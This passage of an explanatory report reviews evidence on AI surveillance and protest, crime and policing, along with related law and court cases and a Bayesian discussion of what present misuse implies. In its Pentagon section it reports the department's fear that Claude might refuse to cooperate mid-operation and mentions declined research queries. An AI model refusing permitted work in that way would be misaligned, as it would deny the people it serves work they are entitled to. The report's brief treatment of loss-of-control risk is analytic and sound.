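The economists took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from face recognition companies, and found 28,023 such purchases by police and other security bodies. They then compared about 340 prefectures (the administrative areas below a province) quarter by quarter.

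Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded within a few quarters. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

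A hidden cause could produce the same pattern. For example, a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology. To address this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather but presumably doesn't affect whether police sign a software contract. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest probably caused the purchases. The economists used an algorithm to select, from 18 weather measurements, the combinations that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China.

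This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24. The direction of the effect seems reliable, though its size is less certain.

### Does the technology prevent unrest?

Beraja and colleagues could not simply compare places with more and less AI, since police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a weaker effect in prefectures that had already bought a lot of face recognition. It did. With both weather and unrest measured in standard deviations, their main estimate is

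effect of favourable weather on unrest ≈ 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is how far the prefecture's stock of police AI is above average, also in standard deviations. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. If A is 1, it falls to 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, although controlling for population made the result somewhat larger and clearer. The estimate also applies to surges in unrest. In a quarter with average weather, the effect of AI on unrest in the same model is close to zero. Face recognition seems to have kept unrest from getting worse in some bad quarters, but this result doesn't show that it reduced unrest in China overall.

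Prefectures that buy AI may just be better run, which could explain the result. To test this, the economists looked at AI bought for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. This is some evidence against that explanation, but both estimates are rough enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. Allowing for police hiring didn't change the result, but the economists could not check everything else a worried police chief might do in the same year, such as recruiting informers.

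### The feedback loop

The economists also looked at firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase in an industry where hardly any firm exports.

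Police contracts can help a firm in two ways. They bring in money, and they give it access to huge numbers of faces, which it can use to train products for shops and banks as well as for police. That closes a loop:

1. Unrest leads police to buy face recognition.
2. The technology helps them to limit later unrest.
3. The contracts help firms to develop more software.
4. Police can buy better products the next time.

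If the loop is strong enough, an autocracy can stay in power and keep innovating, although economists have often expected repression to hold innovation back. Beraja and colleagues measured the first three links separately. They didn't test whether the new software made later policing more effective, so the loop as a whole is an inference. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality, and the study can't show whether face recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

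*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, but mature democracies were not. Trade in other advanced technologies didn't follow this pattern. The surveillance purchases tended to coincide with a decline in democratic institutions, but this doesn't show that they caused the decline, because a government already dismantling those institutions might well buy surveillance AI too.

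### Unrest that nobody reports

GDELT can count only what the news covers, and Chinese news leaves out most protests. Göbel and Steinhardt's *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* compared sources for more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities between 2014 and 2016. Social media recorded 115 times as many protests as English-language international news and 74 times as many as domestic news. The news was most likely to miss small, peaceful protests.

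Events missing from the news do limited damage to the data if the news misses the same share everywhere, but they are a serious problem if surveillance itself changes that share. Suppose a prefecture has 100 protests a year and the news covers 10. If police use their new software to frighten witnesses and the news then covers only 8, the data will show a 20% fall in unrest even though there were still 100 protests.

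Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. This is some reassurance, but their measure is broad, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The total number of events is also puzzling, because the paper's average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter over 8,167 observations implies nearly 20,000 events, about twice the stated number.

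Censorship may also have tightened since then. Göbel and Steinhardt cite an estimate that censors removed less than 7% of protest posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation, checked 2,970 posts about protests from the second half of 2025 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that two-thirds had disappeared. These figures come from different platforms, so they aren't directly comparable, but anyone repeating the 2023 study with recent data would have to account for the possibility that censors now remove more posts.

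### Do people stay at home, or do police get there first?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or action because someone may be watching. Martin Beraja explained the results this way, saying the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, 2023). But protests could also become rarer because police detain organisers beforehand, and the 2023 study can't distinguish between these explanations.

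*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, tries to do so. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, and linked them to the locations of 136,330 protests, about 15 times as many as in the earlier study. If people are afraid of cameras, they should avoid protesting near them. The study found this effect only in the most heavily monitored spots and within 200 metres. Some protests seem to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. Having more cameras did not reliably reduce the number of protests citywide.

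Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The researchers conclude that visible cameras make people more careful about where they protest, while face recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. This agrees with the earlier finding that cameras alone did little. But the result is a correlation, and the data cover cameras, contracts and protests but not police actions, so the claim that police intervene early is an interpretation.

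Experiments can isolate the effect of fear better because researchers randomly choose who hears about surveillance. Two online experiments in China, each with more than 1,000 participants, told everyone about the benefits of surveillance and told some that the state also uses it to control people. Other experiments suggest that awareness of digital surveillance affects people's emotions and attitudes. These results are useful for understanding opinions but are weak evidence about protests. People can tell a researcher they would stay at home without having to act on it, and those who fear the state have a good reason not to admit they would go. Surveys are also unlikely to detect a decision to move a protest two streets away.

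People sometimes dissent more openly when they know they are being watched or censored. Göbel and Steinhardt cite research by Molly Roberts showing that awareness of censorship encourages Chinese internet users to post about sensitive topics. Krakowski (2022) describes research into why being watched can drive people to protest. In one region of communist Poland, each additional secret police officer in a community was associated with an increase in protests of 0.09 standard deviations and a 0.07 fall in sabotage, which the researchers measured by whether people turned up for "voluntary" Saturday work. Communities with more officers therefore resisted less in secret and more in public. This result may not carry over to AI, because a camera may provoke less anger than a neighbour who informs on you.

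### Protests are rising anyway

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has grown along with digital surveillance. They rely on Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, where co-author Kevin Slaten leads research. The monitor logged 14,347 cases between June 2022 and early 2026. Tibetan Review (2026) reports that an analysis for Sky News found a 48% increase in the first 11 months of 2025 over the same months of 2024.

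This is a good argument against the idea that AI gives a government total control, but it doesn't show that surveillance has no effect, because the reasons to protest may have grown faster. Labour protests over unpaid wages, for example, rose by 60% in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, an increase Freedom House links to the slowing economy. The increase might have been larger without surveillance. Face recognition doesn't resolve a builder's complaint about unpaid wages, and it may not deter him if he has nothing left to lose.

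### Repression instead of concessions

Surveillance can change how a government treats people even if the number of protests stays the same. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that because people hide their opposition, an autocrat doesn't know whom to arrest and keeps the peace partly by spending on welfare and other public services for everyone. Once surveillance reveals the determined opponents, in Xu's account, arresting them becomes cheaper than keeping everybody else content. An alternative theory predicts that governments will instead use surveillance to learn what people are unhappy about and fix it.

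Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, ahead of some 280 others. County governments in the early prefectures then spent 4% to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method.

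The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and urban districts. Police in the pilot areas made about 0.1 more political arrests per area each year than police elsewhere, against an average of 0.13. That is roughly ten more political prisoners a year for every 100 counties. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that the remaining ones had learned to hide, but it is not possible to tell which from the data.

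Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, which spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare than expected and about 29 million more on security. The camera pilots had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, though the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not change significantly.

The arrest results are the most convincing, because the pilot counties and the others had followed almost identical trends beforehand. The welfare results are weaker, because the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase, and Xu uses harvests, which depend on much else, as one sign of government support for farmers. Most of the system consisted of databases and ordinary cameras, so the study is evidence about digital surveillance in general. It is only an inference that AI, which makes opponents easier to identify, would push governments further in the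 same direction.

### What happened in Croydon

The evidence on crime is thinner. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met ran live face recognition from fixed cameras in Croydon town centre. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21%. It reports 173 arrests, while the engineering body IET reports 170. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the system raised one false alert.

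The arrests are real, but the fall in crime isn't enough to show that the cameras worked, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Suppose crime in similar town centres fell by 8% over the same months. Then only 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall would need a local explanation, and extra patrols or better street lighting might account for that. Police also tend to choose places that have had an unusually bad year, and crime there often falls back towards its normal level whatever they do. Some offenders may also have moved to the next town centre, which would reduce crime in Croydon but not overall.

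The cameras also ran for only about 2% of the six months. The Met reported one arrest for every 35 minutes of use, so 173 arrests imply about 100 hours. To cut crime by a tenth, the cameras would have had to deter offenders even while switched off, or the arrests would have had to remove some prolific offenders. Both are possible, but the figures don't clearly show either.

### Comparing 268 American cities

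*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police forces adopted face recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in crime in cities that already had it with changes in cities that didn't. This controls for national trends that affect both groups and for constant differences between cities.

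Rates of homicide and other serious violence fell in the cities with face recognition, relative to other cities. The researchers found no sign that face recognition led to over-policing or widened racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. This is the best evidence that the technology can reduce crime, and it counts against the view that it only produces arrests. But the result would be misleading if cities tended to adopt face recognition alongside other improvements, such as more detectives. Violence fell more in the cities that adopted it early, perhaps because police need years to learn to use it well or because those cities were different to begin with.

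A student thesis by Gao, however, found mixed results in Chicago, where police began using face recognition in 2013. Car theft was lower when police used it, but there was no correlation with homicide, assault or robbery. This is much weaker evidence than the study of 268 cities, because it covers only one city and lacks the comparison group that study had. Still, an average benefit across many cities doesn't guarantee a benefit in each.

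### How to find out more

Researchers have reasonably good evidence that Chinese police bought face recognition after unrest, that their suppliers then produced more software, and that counties with new cameras arrested more dissidents. They have only inferred, from good but imperfect comparisons, that the technology reduces protests, or violent crime in American cities. They largely don't know how much of any fall in protests comes from fear, or whether live cameras on a British high street prevent crime or move it elsewhere. Nearly all of this evidence predates the use of language models to read what people write, so the effect of those models on dissent is also unknown.

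A better test of whether live face recognition reduces crime would be cheap, because Britain's new camera vans can't reach every town centre at once. If the Home Office chose at random which town centres got them first, researchers could compare crime there with crime in the places still waiting.

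## What have laws, courts and AI companies done to limit it?

Lawmakers, judges and companies have tried to limit AI surveillance without waiting for better evidence on whether it works. Their limits range from an EU law that covers 27 countries to a few words in one company's contract with the Pentagon. How much each limit protects people depends on who can enforce it, whether anyone would notice a breach, and how easy it is to withdraw.

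### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification (in practice, mostly live face recognition) in public places. The ban is "subject to narrow exceptions", according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*.

The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition applies only to police use, so European companies can still build live systems and sell them abroad. Police can still search stored footage for a face, although the Act counts short delays as "real time" so that they can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The Act also exempts systems that a state uses only for national security.

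Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass a law that allows such uses. A court or independent authority must then approve each one, though in an emergency police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The Met's routine deployments, with more than 17,000 faces on the watchlist, would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

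Italy passed such a law in autumn 2026. Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* reports that police there may scan public places only to prevent specific threats or find missing people. They must create a new database for each event, delete it when the legal time limit expires, and leave out pictures scraped from the web. If police follow these rules, they won't build a permanent national watchlist. But the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns that measures presented as exceptional can quickly start to feel routine.

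The EU's AI Act treats retrospective face recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for biometric identification and some other systems until 2 December 2027, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Until then, police who search stored images are bound mainly by data protection law and their own national rules.

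No regulator appears to have punished anyone for breaking the ban. Police may be obeying it, but regulators are also poorly equipped to detect violations. FRA studied seven EU countries and found that some member states still lacked the necessary rules and supervisory authorities (Sánchez Solís, 2026, *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación en la identificación*). It also criticised the secrecy about which techniques police use.

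That secrecy makes it hard to tell whether Hungary broke the ban. Hungarian authorities used biometric scanning to monitor the 2025 Budapest Pride march, according to TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*. Unless an exception applied, the ban covered comparing faces with a list during the march, but not searching the recordings the next day. Marchers had no way of knowing which the police had done. Chloé Berthélémy of the digital rights network EDRi told TechRadar that the two are equally harmful to people's rights. That seems right about the risk of later punishment, but only a live system lets police identify someone and pull them out of the crowd.

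FRA wants the law to limit the identification of people at peaceful assemblies, according to the summary in its *data protection privacy and new technologies* (2026). In its survey of about 1,000 people at events and in public places, 29% said they might stay away from a demonstration if they knew police were using the technology, though a survey can't show how many actually would.

### The wrong brother

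Shaun Thompson, a black Londoner who volunteers with a group for young people affected by violence, passed the Met's cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The system wrongly matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers questioned him. According to the legal blog Inforrm, the brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson.

Thompson says he showed them bank cards and a passport, but they weren't convinced. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Error rates for strangers are little help in a case like this because brothers often look alike.

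Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. They argued that the Met's policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for, not that live face recognition is always unlawful. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with privacy, free expression or assembly only under rules clear enough for people to foresee how police will apply them, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policy failed this test.

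On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld the Met's policy. According to the court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows the cameras in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations such as those for major events, and where police have intelligence that a wanted person will be nearby. It also sets out who can go on a watchlist. Senior officers must approve each deployment and consider whether it might discourage lawful protest. The judges called these rules "a far cry" from relying on one officer's hunch.

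The Met finds hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if it is in the top quarter for its police area. This rule is clear, but because it is relative, a quarter of the hexagons would still qualify if crime halved everywhere. Thompson and Carlo offered expert evidence that police could use the cameras across most of the city. The judges refused to admit it, saying the cameras' geographical reach didn't help them decide whether the policy was lawful.

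The ruling left a lot undecided:

- **Thompson's stop.** The judges considered only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped him. The Met paid him a settlement.
- **Proportionality.** Nobody asked the judges whether scanning so many people is necessary or proportionate.
- **Discrimination.** The claimants feared that police would use the cameras more in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the court had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge" on this point, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.
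- **Fixed cameras.** The judges declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon, and called the question speculation.

Proportionality may be the most important of these, and whether the scanning is proportionate could differ from place to place. The Met made about one arrest for every 3,300 faces it scanned in the year to September 2025. Hampshire's police made 26 arrests from 406,001 faces, or one in about 15,600, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Suffolk's police scanned 82,590 faces in August 2026 and reported four arrests. Two of those came during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts, so the cameras led to at most two arrests, or one for about every 41,000 faces.

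The case may have had more effect before the judgment than through it. After the claim began, the Met reviewed its policy and stopped putting people on watchlists merely for being "victims" or "associates" of others on the list, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The group's *Responding to today’s judgment* reports that Thompson announced on the day of the ruling that he would appeal. The Court of Appeal does not seem to have ruled yet.

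### A British law, eventually

Britain still has no law specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection law and their own policies. From December 2025 to February 2026, the government consulted on a new law. Months later, a House of Lords committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why the law was taking so long and why police were installing fixed cameras in the meantime. She replied that a legal basis already existed but that 43 forces needed consistent rules, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

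The government published its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body to enforce standards, along with specific powers and duties for police. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the body could pause deployments and that forces would need independent test results showing that their software isn't biased.

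A regulator's power to pause the use of live face recognition would be the biggest change, because police forces now mostly decide for themselves. Essex Police stopped using it in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume. A regulator might have made the same decision, but the force would not have been judging its own work. Parliament has not yet passed any of these proposals, and ministers are meanwhile increasing the number of camera vans fivefold.

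### Data that agencies can buy

American police generally need a warrant to demand a phone's location history, but a government agency can buy much the same information from a data broker without one. Brokers collect it from sources such as phone apps and sell it to advertisers and other customers.

The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened the warrant rule on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a credit union robbery in Virginia. Police had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages to three names, including that of the robber, Okello Chatrie. The court held that obtaining his location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Google's records fixed a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. The court rejected the government's arguments that a short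 extract didn't count as a search and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google.

Police in that case had demanded the data, so the ruling doesn't directly settle cases where an agency buys it. The court's reasoning gives privacy advocates a good argument, since a person's movements are just as revealing when the data comes from a broker. An agency can reply that it forced nobody to hand over data and bought only what any advertiser could buy. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, call the decision one of the century's most important on the Fourth Amendment but think its effect on related kinds of surveillance is uncertain.

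An existing law stops phone and internet companies from volunteering many customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover data brokers. Congress could close this gap. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned the government from buying such records from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it.

Reformers now hope to add a ban to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including messages from Americans who talk to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) backs the pending Government Surveillance Reform Act, mainly because it would require a warrant to search the Americans' messages. More than two dozen groups have also asked Congress to close the "data broker loophole", according to Common Dreams' *As Key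 Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House had voted 235 to 191 for a renewal, but the Senate then voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Some senior Democrats want to attach a renewal to a larger bill before the end of the year. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants.

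### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Bought data was also central to the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Because buying Americans' data in bulk is largely legal, a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried Amodei.

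After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the department's contracts, including work by other contractors.

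OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI listed mass domestic surveillance among its red lines. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. On 2 March the two sides added stronger wording, which appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It has two parts:

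1. "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals."
2. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal information it has bought.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the department will obey the law and also avoid domestic surveillance, or that it will avoid only the surveillance the law already forbids, in which case the promise adds nothing. The second part of the clause favours the first reading, because it mentions bought data, which the law mostly allows. A court would normally hesitate to adopt a reading that made those words pointless.

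"Intentionally" is harder to interpret. If an analyst asks the model to search a foreign suspect's messages, and it also summarises what 5,000 Americans wrote to him, the department could say it was monitoring the foreigner deliberately and the Americans only incidentally. Agencies already collect Americans' messages this way under Section 702. The clause would clearly forbid a project to track protesters in Chicago, but it might not forbid a foreign intelligence project that produced much the same files.

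OpenAI argues that its contract would hold even if the government changed the law, because the contract refers to the laws as they stood when the two sides signed it. The published wording supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites a dated version of the department's weapons directive, but it names the surveillance laws only by title, and Congress can amend those. Other parts of the contract might settle whether such amendments would apply.

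Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running its models only on cloud servers, controlling the filters on them, and having some staff with security clearance follow the work. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its terms.

### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that elected authorities, not vendors, should decide how the state uses AI. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Anthropic's managers. If Congress has allowed some kind of intelligence work, a supplier that forbids it is overruling elected lawmakers through terms of service, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. A department with five AI suppliers might also have to follow five sets of private rules.

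The department also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people could die as a result. The government pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude had declined to answer, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found the fear reasonable and held that the law didn't require Anthropic to have bad intentions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require bad intentions.

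In August a district court had ruled for Anthropic. Hegseth had used two laws for the designation, and that court found that the other law required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The appeals court didn't dispute this, so the two rulings don't conflict.

The argument about elected authorities is strong as a principle, but it fits the facts less well. The department accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance from OpenAI one day before it formally designated Anthropic. OpenAI controls its own filters, so its models could also refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Congress has failed to ban agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, but it has never really decided whether they should. The principle is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop its contractors from using Claude.

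Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties made a different objection in October. They argued that Hegseth had announced the decision before carrying out the review the law requires, and that the ruling would discourage AI companies from setting any limits the department might dislike.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, but bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

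### A camera on a pole

Local limits can work well when people can see whether anyone is breaking them. Evanston, a city near Chicago, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025 after Illinois officials found that federal border agents had been able to access the state's licence plate data. Flock took most of its cameras down, then put them back up without the city's permission. The city ordered the company to remove them, and the contract stayed cancelled.

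New Orleans had less success with a ban. The city council banned police from using face recognition in 2020 but relaxed the rule in 2022 to let officers search for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that police had spent about two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, even though the relaxed rule didn't allow this. The alerts went to officers' phones, so people in the street couldn't tell that anything had changed. Police had paused the alerts a few weeks before the story appeared.

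### Who can enforce a limit, and who would notice a breach?

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who might notice a breach | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live identification | National regulators and courts | Mostly the police themselves | EU lawmakers amend it |
| The Met's policy | Courts and senior officers | People whom officers stop, and readers of the Met's logs | The Met rewrites it |
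| US warrant rule for phone location | Judges | Defendants who learn how police found them | Agencies buy the data instead |
| OpenAI's contract | OpenAI | OpenAI's cleared staff | The department changes supplier |
| Evanston's cancellation | The city | Anyone who looks up | A later council signs a new contract |

Courts can force a government to stop surveillance, but only if someone knows enough about it to sue. Thompson knew because officers stopped him. Most people whose data an agency buys, or whose records a model reads on a classified network, will never find out.

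A company may be the only outsider that can see such use, and only if it looks. Microsoft learned from reporters how the Israeli army was using its servers. A company's refusal is also easy to get around. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it announced its move against Anthropic, and an agency can run an open-weight model without asking anyone. Internal safeguards can disappear even more quietly, as the central privacy reviews at DHS did before Mobile Fortify.

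A law against buying the data would be harder to avoid, because it would apply to every agency whichever model it used. Defendants and journalists would still have to find the breaches, but they could then take them to a judge. Nobody outside OpenAI and the department can easily do that when a contract is breached. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants a quick renewal and has warned officials that the new Congress will pass "a very different 702" in early 2027. That version might include a ban on buying the data.

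## When does misuse today count as evidence about later systems?

Governments have used AI, mostly narrow systems, against protesters, migrants and minorities for about a decade. This record doesn't by itself show that more capable AI will turn out badly in every way, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If police would have bought face recognition either way, the purchase isn't evidence for the hypothesis, however objectionable it may be.

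### One observation, two hypotheses

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

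Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American death statistics. Of the people who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived the year. Learning that someone was at least 75 therefore multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten. But the probability rises only from 0.9% to 8%, because few people die in any one year.

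Suppose we observe that states adopt AI for political control soon after it becomes available. All the numbers here are invented. Before seeing this evidence, someone gives a 20% probability to rulers using stronger AI to entrench themselves, and 20% to AI systems escaping human control. This person thinks early adoption has a 90% probability if rulers will entrench themselves and 30% if they won't, a ratio of 3. They think it has a 45% probability if AI systems will escape human control and 41% if they won't, a ratio of about 1.1.

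| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers will use stronger AI to entrench themselves | 20% | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| AI systems will escape human control | 20% | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |

The same observation more than doubles one probability and barely changes the other.

A ratio of 3 is fairly modest, because a government that isn't trying to hold on to power might also buy cameras to catch burglars. More specific observations can have higher ratios. For example, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more face recognition after unrest, which is harder to explain as ordinary crime fighting.

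The ratio for escape from human control is close to 1 because surveillance mostly involves systems that do what their users want. It might be slightly higher than 1 if governments that rush AI into police work would also rush more capable systems into use. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow systems can do grave harm, but that loss of control depends on AI becoming general. If so, today's surveillance would look much the same whether or not people can control later systems. The probability therefore stays near 20%, and a case for a higher or lower figure needs other evidence.

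### Three errors

One error is to treat copies as independent observations. Britain's 50 camera vans, for example, are closer to one observation than to 50. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 and raise a probability of 20% to 98%. But if a hundred police forces buy the same product because one ministry pays for it, the purchases add almost nothing once we know about the ministry's decision, because they are then about equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

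Countries aren't independent observations. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which neighbours resembled each other but the two variables had no causal connection. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary regression found a relationship in as many as 77% of the simulations, although its false positive rate should be only 5%. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations involving economic development or cultural values. Half were compatible with no association after the researchers controlled for geography and shared ancestry. The study didn't cover surveillance, but governments copy their neighbours and buy from the same few exporters, so the countries with Chinese cameras probably provide far fewer independent observations than there are countries.

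The public also sees only the misuse that somebody exposed. American reporters found improper license plate searches because Flock's software logs each search, whereas Russian law did not require Moscow's police to record their use of face recognition. A count of known abuses can therefore make the more open country look worse.

A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of good behaviour. Suppose misuse by a police force has a 10% chance of coming to light. The chance of hearing nothing is then 90% if the force is misusing its system and about 100% if it isn't, so someone who initially thought misuse was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 47%. Exposed cases show that misuse happens, but they don't show how common it is, because reporters rarely write about ordinary use of plate readers.

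The third error is to extrapolate past a change in how a system works. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they looked for musical harmonics in the spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts how quantum theory later explained the spectrum in an entirely different way. The same error is possible with AI surveillance. The formula for false alerts in face recognition depends on the length of the watchlist. A language model that reads posts for signs of dissent has no watchlist, so the formula can't predict its mistakes.

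In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the hopeful prediction that AI will fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, and that people will learn from the small failures. They object that nobody knows how a future system might fail. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who confidently predicts catastrophe from today's failures. Conclusions about what rulers want should hold up better than conclusions about error rates when the technology changes, because rulers' motives don't depend on the software.

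### Four conditions for carrying a lesson over

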